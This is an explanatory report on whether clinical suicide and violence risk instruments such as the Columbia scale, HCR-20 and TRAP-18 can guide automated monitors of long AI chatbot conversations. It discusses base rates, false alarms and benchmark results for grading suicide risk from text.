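# Can clinical risk assessment instruments guide real-time monitoring of long AI conversations?

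## Clinical risk instruments and conversation monitors: the basics

A risk assessment instrument is a structured set of items that clinicians use to rate a person's risk of suicide or violence. An item may be a question for the patient or a fact to look up in the file, and each has its own scoring rule. Researchers have been designing these instruments for half a century. Conversation monitors are much newer. They are automated systems that scan a user's chat with an AI and raise an alert when they detect signs of danger.

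Companies run monitors because people bring their troubles to chatbots. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (Peart, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) cites a UK survey of 2,028 people in which a third had used an AI assistant for emotional support, companionship or social conversation. Some users are thinking about suicide, and some talk about hurting someone else. Clinicians have long experience of judging these risks, so it seems natural to borrow their tools. Lawmakers have started to push in the same direction. The California Legislature's *CA SB243* requires operators of companion chatbots to "use evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation". It is less clear whether clinical tools would work in a monitor, because their designers mostly assumed an assessor who could question the patient and read the file, and a monitor often has only the chat.

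### Three families of instrument

A severity scale grades a person's present state, such as how far suicidal thinking has gone. The best known is the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale. *Reading Between the Signs* (2025) notes that the US Food and Drug Administration considers it the gold standard in clinical trials. An actuarial instrument adds up item scores and uses a fixed rule to convert the total into a probability or risk band. In structured professional judgment, a trained assessor rates set factors, such as those in the violence risk instrument HCR-20, and then decides on risk and management without a scoring formula.

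Actuarial instruments look easier to implement in software than structured professional judgment, because once the items have scores the rest is arithmetic. In structured professional judgment, as *Violence risk assessment as a medical intervention* describes it, the assessor collects background information, rates each item as absent, partly present or present, and then writes a formulation explaining how the factors combine to produce the risk in this particular person. A language model could produce something that looks like a formulation, but it would often lack the background information. The extra work doesn't seem to improve predictions, since *“Don’t know” scores should be considered when assessing violence risk for youth* reports that the two approaches predict violence about equally well. Treatment settings still tend to prefer structured judgment because it helps staff plan what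 to do for the patient.

A severity grade measures how bad things are now. Showing that a high grade now predicts harm next week requires separate evidence. Much of the disagreement over monitors comes from this difference between measuring current severity and predicting harm.

### From message to alert

Scult, Havlik and colleagues (2026) describe a working monitor in *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health*. Grow Therapy, an American company that connects patients with therapists, gives clients an AI coach to talk to between sessions. Every message a client types goes to two large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT) at once. One writes the coach's reply, while the other checks the message for signs of suicidal thinking, self-harm, psychotic symptoms, partner violence or a medical emergency. If the check finds nothing, the client gets the reply. At a lower level of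 concern, the coach asks whether the client is safe and offers resources. At a higher level, such as active suicidal thinking, the system pauses the conversation, displays a crisis line and notifies the client's therapist, who decides whether to switch the coach back on.

Other monitors follow the same sequence with different components. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, scans conversations on its website with a classifier, a small AI model that sorts text into categories. When the classifier detects possible suicidal thinking, a banner appears with links to helplines. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (Areias, Botelho and colleagues, 2026) presents a two-stage detector. A light classifier reads each new message together with everything before it and labels the message safe, self-harm or harm to others. A slower reasoning model then rechecks the flagged messages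 to filter out metaphor, exaggeration and accounts of past episodes with no sign of current risk.

Every design has an alert threshold, the score or probability above which a monitor triggers a given response. Designers can set it too high or too low. At Grow Therapy, clinicians reviewing conversations found that the monitor was interrupting chats to send people with panic-like symptoms to crisis resources. The company recalibrated the thresholds, and Scult and colleagues report that the monitor then made fewer unnecessary interruptions and was no worse at detecting genuine concern.

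A monitor is separate from the chatbot's reply to a distressed user, though the two are easy to confuse. Companies shape the reply through training and standing instructions to the model, and Anthropic describes that work separately from its classifier. A monitor can raise a correct alert even if the chatbot's reply is useless, and a kind reply doesn't mean that a monitor is running. Recognising distress doesn't guarantee a good reply. Nix (2026), in *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*, reported on research in which chatbots were good at spotting distress but frequently failed to refer users to help.

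Benchmarks cause a second confusion, because most of the published numbers come from them and most of them grade chatbots' replies. Peart and colleagues worked with three mental health support workers to write nine scenarios in which a user drops five hints of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse during an everyday chat. They gave six chatbots the hints either all in one message or spread over 21 turns. Four of the six met the support workers' standard in 26–59% of conversations when the hints came together, but in only 3–6% when they were spread out. The other two, both Claude models, did much better, at 59–87% on the spread-out version. This is a worrying result about replies, but we can infer little from it about whether a separate monitor, reading the same 21 turns only to look for danger, would have caught the pattern.

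Even a benchmark that scores "detection" may use the word for something other than predicting a person's risk. The rubric in the *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025) has graders mark whether the chatbot detects signs of suicide risk, asks direct questions and takes appropriate action, all of which they can judge only from what the chatbot wrote. For *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), a validation study of the same benchmark, researchers generated 90 conversations in which LLMs played users whose level of suicide risk clinicians had set in advance. Because these users were simulated, a good score in that study can't show that a real person's risk was predicted.

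### Base rates and false alarms

Four quantities describe how well a monitor, or a clinical instrument, sorts people. The base rate is the share of a population that has the condition or outcome in question within a stated period. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a test flags. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who are true cases, and it is the number that matters most to whoever has to act on an alert. It follows from the other three:

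PPV = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

In a group of 1,000 people with a base rate of 1%, ten are true cases. A monitor with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity would flag eight of them. It would also flag a tenth of the 990 people who are not cases, which makes 99 false alarms.

| | True cases | Non-cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 | 99 | 107 |
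| Not flagged | 2 | 891 | 893 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

The positive predictive value (PPV) is 8/107, or about 7.5%. Although the test sounds rather good, more than nine in ten of its alerts concern someone who is not in danger.

Increasing sensitivity so that the monitor caught all ten cases would raise the PPV only to about 9%. Raising specificity from 90% to 99% would raise it to about 45%, because false alarms come from the very large group of people who are fine. If the base rate were 0.1% instead of 1%, the original monitor's PPV would drop below 1%.

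A detector can have a high PPV in testing and a low one in use if risk is much rarer in real conversations than in the test set. Areias and colleagues tested their detector on 400 synthetic conversations and measured a sensitivity of 0.92, a specificity of 0.85 and a PPV of 0.92. But psychologists had judged 264 of those conversations to contain real risk. At a base rate of 1%, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a PPV of about 6%.

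The same arithmetic applies in clinics. In *Risk Assessment Tools and Data-Driven Approaches for Predicting and Preventing Suicidal Behavior*, Velupillai, Hadlaczky and colleagues (2019) consider a high-risk clinical group in which 500 people in 100,000 die by suicide in a year. They put the positive predictive value (PPV) of a method with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity at about 5% in this group (the formula gives 4.3%). In their view, such a method could still be useful, depending on what the response costs and how well it works. A cheap response that lowers risk even slightly could save many lives if it reached enough people.

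All these numbers also depend on what counts as a true case. A true case might be a conversation that a psychologist would call risky, a person who is having suicidal thoughts today, or a person who attempts suicide within a month. Each definition has its own base rate, and a monitor can perform well under one and badly under another.

### The argument for instrument-guided monitors

The case for letting clinical instruments guide conversation monitors rests on five premises:

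1. An instrument's items can be scored from what users type.
2. The scores predict harm well enough among chatbot users.
3. Repeated scoring over a conversation gives timely warning.
4. The responses help people more than the alarms hurt them.
5. Telling others, such as a relative, a crisis service or the police, is justified.

How many of these a company needs depends on what it plans to do with an alert. Showing a helpline number requires no justification for telling others, since nobody else is told. It may not require much prediction either, because offering help to a person who is in distress now makes sense whether or not harm would have followed. Escalation, which means passing a flagged conversation, or news of it, to a person, requires far more. A company that calls the police is acting on a belief about what the user will do, so it needs the scores to forecast harm early enough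 for the call to matter and to be right often enough to justify breaking confidentiality.

The premises about prediction and benefit also depend on each other. A PPV of 7.5% may be acceptable if a flag triggers a banner but indefensible if it sends a police officer to the user's door. Even mild responses have downsides, though. *Beyond Simulations* (2026), a study of 20,000 real conversations with an AI therapist, used an LLM judge to decide which chats to flag. The researchers told the judge that false positives are "deeply harmful", but also that people with suicidal thoughts are often circumspect and that missing them can have huge consequences. No threshold can eliminate both false positives and missed cases.

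### Three positions

Krishnan, Ahn and Kim (2026), in *Beyond the Flag*, propose basing the monitor on a clinical instrument. An LLM would grade severity on levels drawn from the Columbia scale, and the response would match the level. They argue that a yes-or-no flag is inadequate because someone who wishes not to exist and someone with a plan and the means to carry it out need different responses. A system that can't tell them apart must either treat every disclosure as an emergency or give everyone the same mild answer. The idea is attractive, but their evidence mainly concerns whether text can be scored. The reference labels are one psychiatrist's readings of 516 single Reddit posts, with no record of what happened to the people who wrote them, and the authors say they did not measure suicide risk.

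AI companies seem to use structured assessment later in the process, if at all. Anthropic's published protocol mentions evidence-based methods for judging how specific and imminent a suicide risk is, but for concerns raised outside its automated detection, such as through user reports. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) limits "structured criteria" to the few cases that go to in-depth investigation.

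Official guidance in England supports the opposite view, that risk scores should not trigger action at all. In 2022 the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes clinical guidelines, said that clinicians should not use risk tools and scales to predict suicide or repeated self-harm, or to decide who gets treatment. The University of Manchester's *Clinical guidelines on risk assessment* summarises the rule. NHS England's *Staying safe from suicide* calls risk prediction "unreliable because suicidal thoughts can change quickly" and advises practitioners to understand each person's situation and manage their safety. Saltz and Leibowicz (2026) heard similar doubts from people in the field for *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer for the non-profit Partnership on AI. Someone labelled "low-risk" may soon act on thoughts they never voiced, and a "high-risk" label may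 harm someone who has already recovered.

It isn't clear how far a rule for clinics applies to a chatbot company. A clinician can drop the score and talk to every patient about what they need, but a company with hundreds of millions of users can't have a person do that. It needs an automated process to choose which conversations get attention, and even a general-purpose filter with no clinical basis is a kind of risk score. Still, anyone who wants to act on an instrument's output in a chat has to explain why it should work better there than in the clinics that were told to stop acting on such scores.

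A more modest proposal, between these two, is to use instruments to shape the chatbot's reply without using them to predict anything. Saltz and Leibowicz report a suggestion that chatbots could act like the lay "gatekeepers" whom suicide prevention programmes train to ask directly about suicide, persuade the person to seek help and refer them to it. Areias and colleagues built a similar system. Once their detector confirms a risk, the system gives the chatbot a protocol that draws on the Columbia scale and on safety planning, in which a person identifies their own warning signs, ways of coping and contacts. With the protocol, the estimated chance that psychologists would judge a reply a proper escalation rose from 63% to 88.5% for GPT-5-chat and from 28% to 87.5% for Qwen3.5-27B. The conversations were synthetic, so these gains reflect expert judgements of the replies, not outcomes for real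 users.

This proposal avoids the hardest premise, that scores predict harm among chatbot users. It also does not need to justify telling anyone else, because the matter stays between the chatbot and the user. It still needs a monitor to detect when to ask, and that monitor will have a threshold and a false alarm rate like any other detector. However, a mistake would usually result only in an unnecessary question.

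## What suicide and violence instruments measure

Clinicians use risk assessment instruments to grade severity, forecast harm within some period, explain why a person is at risk, and plan what people will do about it. No instrument does all four equally well, and a conversation monitor built from an instrument's items will also have its limits.

An invented patient, Mark, illustrates the differences. He is 41 and has severe depression. He lost his job in the spring, blames his manager, and has been drinking heavily ever since. Nine years ago, after a divorce, he also drank heavily. During those months he assaulted a neighbour, which led to a conviction, and later tried to kill himself. He is now on a psychiatric ward, where he tells a doctor that for two weeks he has wished he were dead and thought about killing himself. He has considered how he might do it, but says he won't act on the thoughts.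 Yesterday he was irritable all afternoon and verbally threatened a nurse. His brother has told the staff that Mark stopped answering his phone before both the assault and the suicide attempt.

### The Columbia scale

The Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale (C-SSRS) gives a severity grade. The table condenses the six questions of its short screener from the primary-care form of the Columbia Lighthouse Project's *Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale* (2026).

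| Question | What a yes means | Period | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wish to be dead, or to fall asleep and not wake up | Past month | Mental health referral |
| 2 | Thoughts of killing oneself | Past month | Mental health referral |
| 3 | Thoughts about how one might do it | Past month | Mental health referral |
| 4 | Some intention of acting on the thoughts | Past month | Mental health consultation and safety precautions |
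| 5 | A plan, at least partly worked out, and an intention to carry it out | Past month | Mental health consultation and safety precautions |
| 6 | Any attempt, or any preparation for one | Lifetime | Mental health referral |
| 6 | The same | Past three months | Mental health consultation and safety precautions |

The first five questions of the C-SSRS run from least to most severe, and the most severe one a person answers yes to sets their grade for suicidal thoughts. The interviewer asks everyone questions 1 and 2, but asks questions 3 to 5 only if the person says yes to question 2. Everyone gets question 6, which is about suicidal behaviour, including people who deny any suicidal thoughts. Earlier approaches put suicidal thoughts and behaviour on a single continuum. The C-SSRS measures them separately, so a person can have a low grade for thoughts and still have a recent attempt on record.

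The differences between grades can be small. The University of Utah's *Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale* defines question 1 for raters as covering a wish not to be alive any more. Question 2 requires thoughts of ending one's life, but without a method, intent or plan. Questions 3 and 4 differ in whether the person has any intention of acting. Someone in distress may not make these distinctions unprompted, so the interviewer has to ask.

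Mark answers yes to questions 1, 2 and 3 and no to 4 and 5, so his grade is 3. Because of his attempt nine years ago, his answer to question 6 is yes for his lifetime but no for the past three months. In primary care, these answers lead to a referral. An emergency department that followed the triage rules on FPnotebook, a medical reference site, would class him as moderate risk, take safety precautions and consider a mental health consultation before he left. His state is the same in both places, so the difference comes only from their policies for responding to it. The Columbia Lighthouse Project presents its own list of responses as a "possible" protocol.

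All the questions are about the past and none specifies a future period, so "moderate risk" is a label for a set of answers, with no probability attached. On another version of the form, the Columbia Lighthouse Project has interviewers ask about the worst point in the person's life as well as the past month, because some research suggests that the worst point predicts later suicide better than the person's current state does.

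Unlike the screener, the full scale rates how often the thoughts come, how long they last, how much the person can control them, what deters the person from acting and the reasons for the thoughts. It also has a longer section on attempts and preparations. In *Toward integrating clinical and non-clinical associates of suicidality*, a study of young people in Nairobi, participants completed the full scale on their own in about five minutes, so a person could in principle type the answers to a chatbot.

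Grading is harder for a monitor that only reads the conversation and can't ask questions. Mark's grade depends on his two "no" answers as well as his three "yes" answers. If he had told a chatbot that he was thinking about how he might kill himself, and had written nothing about intent, the monitor could infer a grade of at least 3 but couldn't rule out a 4 or 5.

### The VRAG-R

The Violence Risk Appraisal Guide (VRAG) is an actuarial instrument that forecasts violent reoffending. *Replicating the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide* describes how its developers studied 618 violent offenders with mental disorders at a hospital in Ontario. They followed these people for an average of nearly seven years after discharge and recorded new charges and convictions for violence. They then selected and weighted items by how well each one separated the people who were violent again from the rest.

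Wirove, Olver and Haag (2022), in *Discrimination and Calibration Properties of the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide–Revised*, list the 12 items of the 2013 revision, the VRAG-R:

- whether the person lived with both parents until 16, had trouble at elementary school, or had a conduct disorder before 15
- any history of alcohol or drug problems
- age and marital status at the time of the index offence, meaning the offence that led to the assessment
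- records of violent, non-violent and sexual offending, of earlier admissions to correctional institutions, and of failures on conditional release
- a rating of antisocial behaviour taken from a separate instrument, the Psychopathy Checklist.

Each item has its own range of points, such as −7 to +2 for age at the index offence and −2 to +6 for earlier admissions to correctional institutions. The scorer adds up the points and assigns the total, which can run from −34 to +46, to one of nine bins. Each bin has a rate of new violence taken from the development sample. In the top bin, 80% of people committed new violence within five years and 91% within fifteen. These rates may not apply to other groups, and Wirove and colleagues found them too high for people in Alberta whom courts had judged not criminally responsible.

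A scorer can complete the VRAG-R without meeting Mark if his file covers his childhood, schooling and criminal record in enough detail. His suicidal thoughts, the loss of his job and yesterday's threat don't affect his score. Every item is static, so his score will be the same next year unless he offends again. A monitor that used the VRAG-R would produce the same number at the first message of a conversation and at the two-hundredth.

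Two of the instrument's items require an index offence, and most chatbot users have presumably never committed one. The instrument has no valid score for people without an index offence, and its published rates describe people who had already been violent. Even when the right files exist, they can contain too little information. Wirove and colleagues had enough to score 478 of the 574 people in their population. They treat a detailed file as sufficient, but the US Bureau of Justice Assistance's profile of the tool, *Violence Risk Appraisal Guide Revised (VRAG-R)*, lists an interview as required and gives the time needed as one to four hours.

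### Ward checklists

Two short checklists forecast violence over the next 24 hours, and they come closer to real-time monitoring than the other instruments here. Nurses on psychiatric wards fill them in from what they see and hear.

*The Predictive Properties of Violence Risk Instruments May Increase by Adding Items* describes how nurses use the Brøset Violence Checklist. On each shift, they spend about an hour with the patients and then mark six signs as present or absent: confusion, irritability, boisterousness, verbal threats, physical threats and attacks on objects. Each sign present scores one point. Under the standard guidelines in *Effects of Implementing the Short-Term Assessment of Risk and Treatability*, a score of 0 suggests a low risk, and 1 or 2 suggests a moderate risk that warrants preventive measures. At 3 or more, staff should take those measures immediately and activate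 their plans for managing an attack.

The signs sound vague, so wards define them. *East London Modified-Broset as Decision-Making Tool to Predict Seclusion* uses "confused" only when a patient's thinking is so disordered that they struggle to take in what staff tell them. "Boisterous" means being loud, or banging on things for attention without intending to damage them.

The Dynamic Appraisal of Situational Aggression (DASA) grew out of the Brøset checklist and has seven items: irritability, impulsivity, unwillingness to follow directions, sensitivity to perceived provocation, anger when staff deny a request, negative attitudes and verbal threats. A score of 1 to 3 means moderate risk and 4 or more means high risk. Nurses in the Finnish study *Interventions following a high violence risk assessment score* rated patients' behaviour over the previous 12 hours, while *Using a short‐term risk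 assessment and compassion focused staff support groups* gives the rating period as 24 hours. On the wards in *A tool to evaluate proportionality and necessity*, each patient's primary nurse worked out the score at six every evening.

Mark scores 2 on the Brøset checklist for yesterday, one point for irritability and one for the verbal threat. That puts him at moderate risk of aggression over the following day. If he sleeps well and is calm in the morning, he may score 0. His suicidal thoughts don't affect the result, since neither checklist has an item on suicide.

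These tools would appeal to the designer of a monitor because they are short, staff repeat them often, they concern present behaviour, and each score band has a set response. Some DASA items even have an obvious counterpart in a chat, such as a user who gets angry when the chatbot refuses a request. But the forecast depends on the ward as much as on the patient. People there live close together, often against their will, and nurses have to refuse requests and give directions all day. A man at home who swears at a chatbot may be just as irritable as Mark, but there is no reason to assume that the same score means the same chance of violence.

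In *Instruments for Short‐Term (24 h) Violence Risk Assessment*, Väätäinen, Björkqvist and colleagues (2025) reviewed nine studies of short-term violence risk tools used with adolescents. They found that staff, mostly nurses, did the scoring, with a clear lack of involvement by the young people. A chat log contains only the person's own words, with no observations from anyone who has watched them.

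Even on a ward, the reliability of a low score depends on how well staff observe the patient. *Aligning Assessment With Intervention*, a hospital improvement project, reviewed 107 injuries recorded in 2023 and found that 40 had come with a Brøset score of 0 and another 16 with a score of 1. The project treated this as a gap in practice and stressed that the checklist works only if staff score it accurately. That may be right, but the counts alone don't show whether staff scored carelessly or the violence came without visible signs.

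### The HCR-20

Structured professional judgment is meant to explain why Mark is at risk and what would help him, which neither a grade nor a forecast does. The HCR-20 is the most widely studied instrument of this type for violence. *Rating Sheet for Version 3 of the HCR-20* (Douglas, Hart and colleagues, 2013) fits the instrument's 20 factors on a single page.

Ten historical factors cover the person's whole life: violence, other antisocial behaviour, relationships, employment, substance use, major mental disorder, personality disorder, traumatic experiences, violent attitudes, and response to treatment or supervision. Five clinical factors cover recent problems with insight, violent thoughts or intent, symptoms of major mental disorder, instability, and response to treatment or supervision. Five risk-management factors cover future professional services and plans, living situation, personal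 support, response to treatment or supervision, and stress or coping. *Predicting violence in female forensic inpatients with substance use disorders* gives the clinical period as the past six months and the risk-management period as the next six.

Rating these factors is an early part of the job. Challinor, Ogundalu and colleagues (2021), in *The empirical evidence base for the use of the HCR-20*, set out the seven steps of Version 3, which in Mark's case might go as follows:

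1. Gather information. The assessor interviews Mark, reads his hospital and court records and talks to his brother.
2. Rate whether each factor is present. Violence, employment problems and substance use all are.
3. Rate how relevant each factor is to Mark's own risk. Drinking is highly relevant, since it preceded the assault.
4. Write a formulation that ties the relevant factors together.
5. Describe scenarios, meaning the kinds of violence that Mark might plausibly commit and the circumstances that would lead to them.
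6. Recommend ways to manage the risk in those scenarios.
7. Record final judgments of low, moderate or high on future violence, serious physical harm and imminent violence.

The third step, judging relevance, distinguishes the method from a checklist, because two patients with the same 20 presence ratings can differ completely in which factors matter. Palo Alto University's *General Violence Risk* defines a factor as relevant if it contributed to past violence, influences the person's decision to act violently, interferes with solving problems without violence, or needs to be managed to reduce the risk.

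Mark's formulation could read like this. When he loses something important, he takes it as a humiliation and starts drinking. He then withdraws from his brother, who normally steadies him. Drunk and alone, he turns on a person he is angry with or on himself. One scenario is that he confronts his former manager after a night of drinking. Based on this formulation, the plan is to start alcohol treatment on the ward and have Mark's brother phone him every evening after his discharge. If Mark doesn't pick up, the community team visits the next day. A missed call is a warning sign for Mark because of something his brother noticed. It would mean nothing for most patients, and no general list of risk factors includes it.

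Challinor and colleagues conclude that the HCR-20 as a whole "is not a measure, it is a decision-making tool", but researchers have mostly studied it as a measure. They convert the presence ratings to 0, 1 or 2 and add them up, although the manual for Version 2 warned that for clinical purposes this "makes little sense". Of the 191 studies of Version 2 in the review, 92% relied on summed scores. None of the 21 studies of Version 3 examined the scenario or management steps. Some clinicians also use totals. According to *Discriminative and predictive validity of risk assessment measures for women incarcerated*, clinicians in the Australian state of Victoria first rate the historical factors from a prisoner's file, and only women who score at least 8 out of 20 get the full assessment.

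Software that rated all 20 factors of the HCR-20 from a chat and added up the ratings would use it the way much of the published research does. This would also turn the HCR-20 into an actuarial instrument, with no formulation or plan.

The assessors are usually psychologists or psychiatrists, and they need a lot of material. *Evaluation of a modified procedure for rating the presence of HCR-20 V3* (Minoudis, Singh and colleagues, 2025) covers assessments in prisons and secure hospitals, where clinicians drew on interviews, observation and institutional records. Even so, 37 of the 225 assessments had at least one unrated factor, because clinicians sometimes left one out when they lacked the case history. Personality disorder was the factor most often left unrated. If clinicians lack the history to rate some factors for people who have lived in an institution for months, assessors with only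 a chat log will have to leave far more unrated.

### The TRAP-18

J. Reid Meloy, a forensic psychologist, developed the TRAP-18 (Terrorist Radicalization Assessment Protocol) for a much rarer danger, planned attacks by people who mostly act alone. Guldimann and Meloy (2020), in *Assessing the threat of lone-actor terrorism*, distinguish this work, called threat assessment, from traditional violence risk assessment. A risk assessor estimates how likely someone is to be violent at a given time, starting from the base rate in a group the person belongs to. A threat assessor follows one person as events unfold and pays close attention to the target and the situation. Palo Alto University's *What Should Forensic Psychologists Consider When Conducting Violence Risk Assessment* describes the focus of threat assessment as "not only who the person is, but what they are moving toward".

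Eight of the 18 indicators are proximal warning behaviours, which suggest that risk is accelerating. The first two columns below abbreviate the definitions in Guldimann and Meloy, who warn against using short versions for real assessments without training. The third column lists what a chat log might contain.

| Warning behaviour | Meaning | Possible trace in a chat log |
|---|---|---|
| Pathway | Researching, planning, preparing or carrying out an attack | Some of it, if the user involves the chatbot |
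| Fixation | A growing preoccupation with a person or cause, while work and social life deteriorate | The preoccupation, but the deterioration only if the user mentions it |
| Identification | Seeing oneself as a warrior, an agent of a cause or a follower of earlier attackers | The user's descriptions of themselves |
| Novel aggression | A first act of violence, unrelated to the planned attack | Only the user's own report |
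| Energy burst | More frequent or more varied activity related to the target | Only the activity that involves the chatbot |
| Leakage | Telling a third party about an intent to attack | Possibly the chat itself, but not what the user tells other people |
| Last resort | Signs that the person feels violence is necessary and time is short | The user's statements |
| Directly communicated threat | A threat to the target or the police | Only the user's own report or draft |

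Someone who tells a chatbot about an intended attack has disclosed it, but this may not count as leakage. The concept is older than chatbots, and its definition leaves unclear whether software is a third party.

The ten distal characteristics, which concern a person's background and outlook, are a personal grievance combined with moral outrage, an ideology that justifies violence, rejection by a group the person wanted to join, dependence on an online community, a serious setback at work, increasingly absolute and contemptuous thinking, failure to form a lasting intimate relationship, mental disorder, tactical inventiveness and a history of criminal violence. Several of these are common, and Mark has at least two, the setback at work and a mental disorder, although nothing about him suggests that he is preparing an attack.

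Guldimann and Meloy combine the indicators using a rule borrowed from weather forecasting. A cluster of distal characteristics with no warning behaviour calls for a "watch", in which the team monitors the case and reviews it regularly. Any single warning behaviour calls for a "warning" and active management, which can include interviewing the person and their family, checking records and following their social media. They make an exception for grievance, ideology and changed thinking together, which probably justify active management even if nobody has seen a warning behaviour.

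The result is a priority for action, closer to a plan than to a forecast. Guldimann and Meloy say that attacks are too rare to predict accurately, and they present the watch-and-warning rule as a hypothesis with no empirically derived cut-off. Amman, Kupper and Meloy (2026), in *The Tree of Life Synagogue Attack*, cite a dataset of more than 500 attackers, all of whom had shown at least one warning behaviour, with an average of five. They add that retrospective cases include evidence that came to light only after the attack, so working a case in real time is quite different. The dataset also includes only attackers, so it can't show how many people display a warning behaviour and never hurt anyone, the figure a monitor's designer would most need.

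Amman and colleagues advise assessors to read the indicators as patterns instead of looking for single variables. This is a reason not to use the TRAP-18 as a list of phrases for a classifier to match.

### What a chat log leaves out

| Instrument | Who fills it in | From what | Period | Missing from a chat log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-SSRS | A clinician or the patient | Answers to set questions, sometimes with family accounts and records | Past month, past three months or lifetime | Answers to questions nobody asked, family accounts |
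| VRAG-R | A trained assessor | Criminal, school and hospital files, sometimes an interview | Five years or more ahead | Official records, the rating from the Psychopathy Checklist |
| Brøset checklist | A ward nurse | About an hour with patients per shift | Next 24 hours | Loudness, physical threats, attacks on objects |
| DASA | A ward nurse | Observation over the past 12 or 24 hours | Next 24 hours | Reactions to staff and to other patients |
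| HCR-20 V3 | Usually a psychologist or psychiatrist | Interviews, observation, records, informants | Whole life, past six months, next six months | Records, informants, confirmation of the support in place |
| TRAP-18 | A trained threat assessor | Interviews with the person and others, records, online activity | No fixed horizon | Behaviour offline, threats to others, criminal and psychiatric records |

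A user can tell a chatbot about a conviction or a diagnosis, but the monitor has no records to check the claim against. Some users will leave out what embarrasses them, and others will be writing fiction or asking on behalf of a friend.

If a chatbot user never mentions a past suicide attempt, there may have been none, or the subject may not have come up. A monitor that scores every unmentioned item as zero will therefore rate reticent people as safe. By contrast, a score of 0 on the Brøset checklist means that staff have spent time with the patient and seen none of the six signs. An HCR-20 assessor who has no reliable information on an item can mark it as omitted rather than absent.

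If Mark had spent an evening before his admission typing to a chatbot about his manager, the log might have shown his anger, his drinking and perhaps the wish to be dead. It probably wouldn't have included the conviction or the earlier attempt. The chatbot could have filled some of those gaps by asking, and Mark could have answered all six Columbia questions in a minute or two. But asking might never have uncovered the unanswered phone calls, because he may not be aware of that habit.

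## Scoring an instrument from chat text

Whether software can score an instrument from what users type depends heavily on whether they were asked its questions. Chatbot users mostly volunteer information in no set order, so monitoring software has to identify which items their remarks relate to.

### Answers and volunteered remarks

Unlike an interview form, a chat log has no blanks to show which of an instrument's questions were never asked. When an interviewer asks a woman whether she intends to act on her suicidal thoughts, she can say yes, say no, hedge or refuse to answer, and the interviewer learns something each time. If the interviewer forgets to ask, a colleague can spot the blank on the form. But suppose she tells a chatbot that she keeps thinking about death. On the Columbia scale this could mean a wish to be dead, thoughts of killing herself, or neither, and she hasn't mentioned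 a method, any intent or a past attempt.

In a chat, an item can be present, denied or unknown, but a yes-or-no item on a form allows only two answers. Scoring unknown items as absent makes people who disclose little look safe, while scoring them as present would raise an alert about nearly everyone. A monitor could instead report a range, like Mark's "at least 3", but its designers would then have to decide which response a range should trigger.

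Answers are often missing even where staff are supposed to ask for them. According to *A machine learning approach to identifying suicide risk*, crisis counselling guidelines suggest at least three questions about suicide risk, but services follow them unevenly and some studies find that clients often aren't asked. Questionnaires also miss people. Fierce Healthcare's *AI in action* describes a study in which the company NeuroFlow searched patients' free-text entries for language suggesting suicidal thoughts. NeuroFlow reported that 58% of the people it found might otherwise have gone unnoticed, including 19% who had never completed the usual depression questionnaire. The company was studying its own product, so the figure deserves some caution, but people plausibly mention things in passing that they never put on a form.

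### Grading forum posts

Krishnan and colleagues' benchmark of 516 posts from a Reddit forum about suicide is the most direct test of whether software can grade severity from unprompted text. A psychiatrist sorted the posts into four levels.

| Level | What the post contains | Posts | Response it calls for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator | Worry about someone else, shared resources or a general mention of suicide | 127 | Make resources available |
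| Ideation | A wish not to exist, hopelessness or serious distress, with no plan | 54 | Talk to the person, plan for safety, follow up |
| Behavior | Active suicidal thoughts with signs such as considering a method or having the means | 123 | Prompt evaluation |
| Attempt | A past or imminent attempt, a goodbye or an immediate plan | 212 | Emergency care |

Unlike the Columbia scale, this version puts thoughts and behaviour on a single line, with attempts at the top.

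Krishnan and colleagues compared two main kinds of tool. The first was OpenAI's moderation service, which developers use to filter content. It returns scores for self-harm but no severity levels, so the researchers divided the scores into four bands by hand. The second was a set of LLMs given a clinical prompt, in which the psychiatrist defined each level and explained the main distinctions, such as whether the writer has a plan or is worried about a friend.

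Their headline measure is macro F1. It starts from the tool's PPV and sensitivity at each level, where the true cases are the posts that the psychiatrist put at that level. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × PPV × sensitivity / (PPV + sensitivity)

F1 is high only if PPV and sensitivity are both high. If a tool put 200 posts at the top level, Attempt, and 150 of them were among the 212 that belonged there, its PPV for that level would be 75%, its sensitivity 71% and its F1 0.73. Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for the four levels, so the 54 Ideation posts count as much as the 212 Attempt posts.

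| Method | Macro F1 | Posts at exactly the right level | F1 for the top two levels against the bottom two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.238 | 25% | 0.565 |
| OpenAI moderation, best version | 0.395 | 49% | 0.860 |
| Simple classifier trained on word frequencies | 0.400 | 57% | 0.858 |
| Claude Fable 5, clinical prompt | 0.520 | 52% | 0.773 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, clinical prompt | 0.562 | 59% | 0.836 |
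| Claude Haiku 4.5, clinical prompt and written reasoning | 0.435 | 45% | 0.710 |

The word-frequency classifier shows why the researchers preferred macro F1 to plain accuracy. It classified more posts correctly than any LLM except Haiku, but it never assigned the Ideation level. A system built on it could not identify someone who is suffering but has no plan, the person for whom a conversation might be the right response.

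The moderation tool overused the top level, Attempt. It assigned that level to 69 of the 123 posts the psychiatrist had rated Behavior and 21 of the 54 rated Ideation. If an Attempt rating triggered an emergency response, at least 90 people would have received one despite the psychiatrist's lower rating.

The tool scored much higher on the two-way split, at 0.860, but a rule that called every post severe would have scored 0.79, because 335 of the 516 posts belonged to the top two levels. Several of the LLMs did no better than that rule, which suggests that they placed many severe posts too low. One version of Google's Gemini recognised only 94 of the 212 Attempt posts, even with an extra instruction to choose the higher level when in doubt. An engineer choosing between these tools would have to accept either too many flagged emergencies or too few, and macro F1 doesn't show which is worse.

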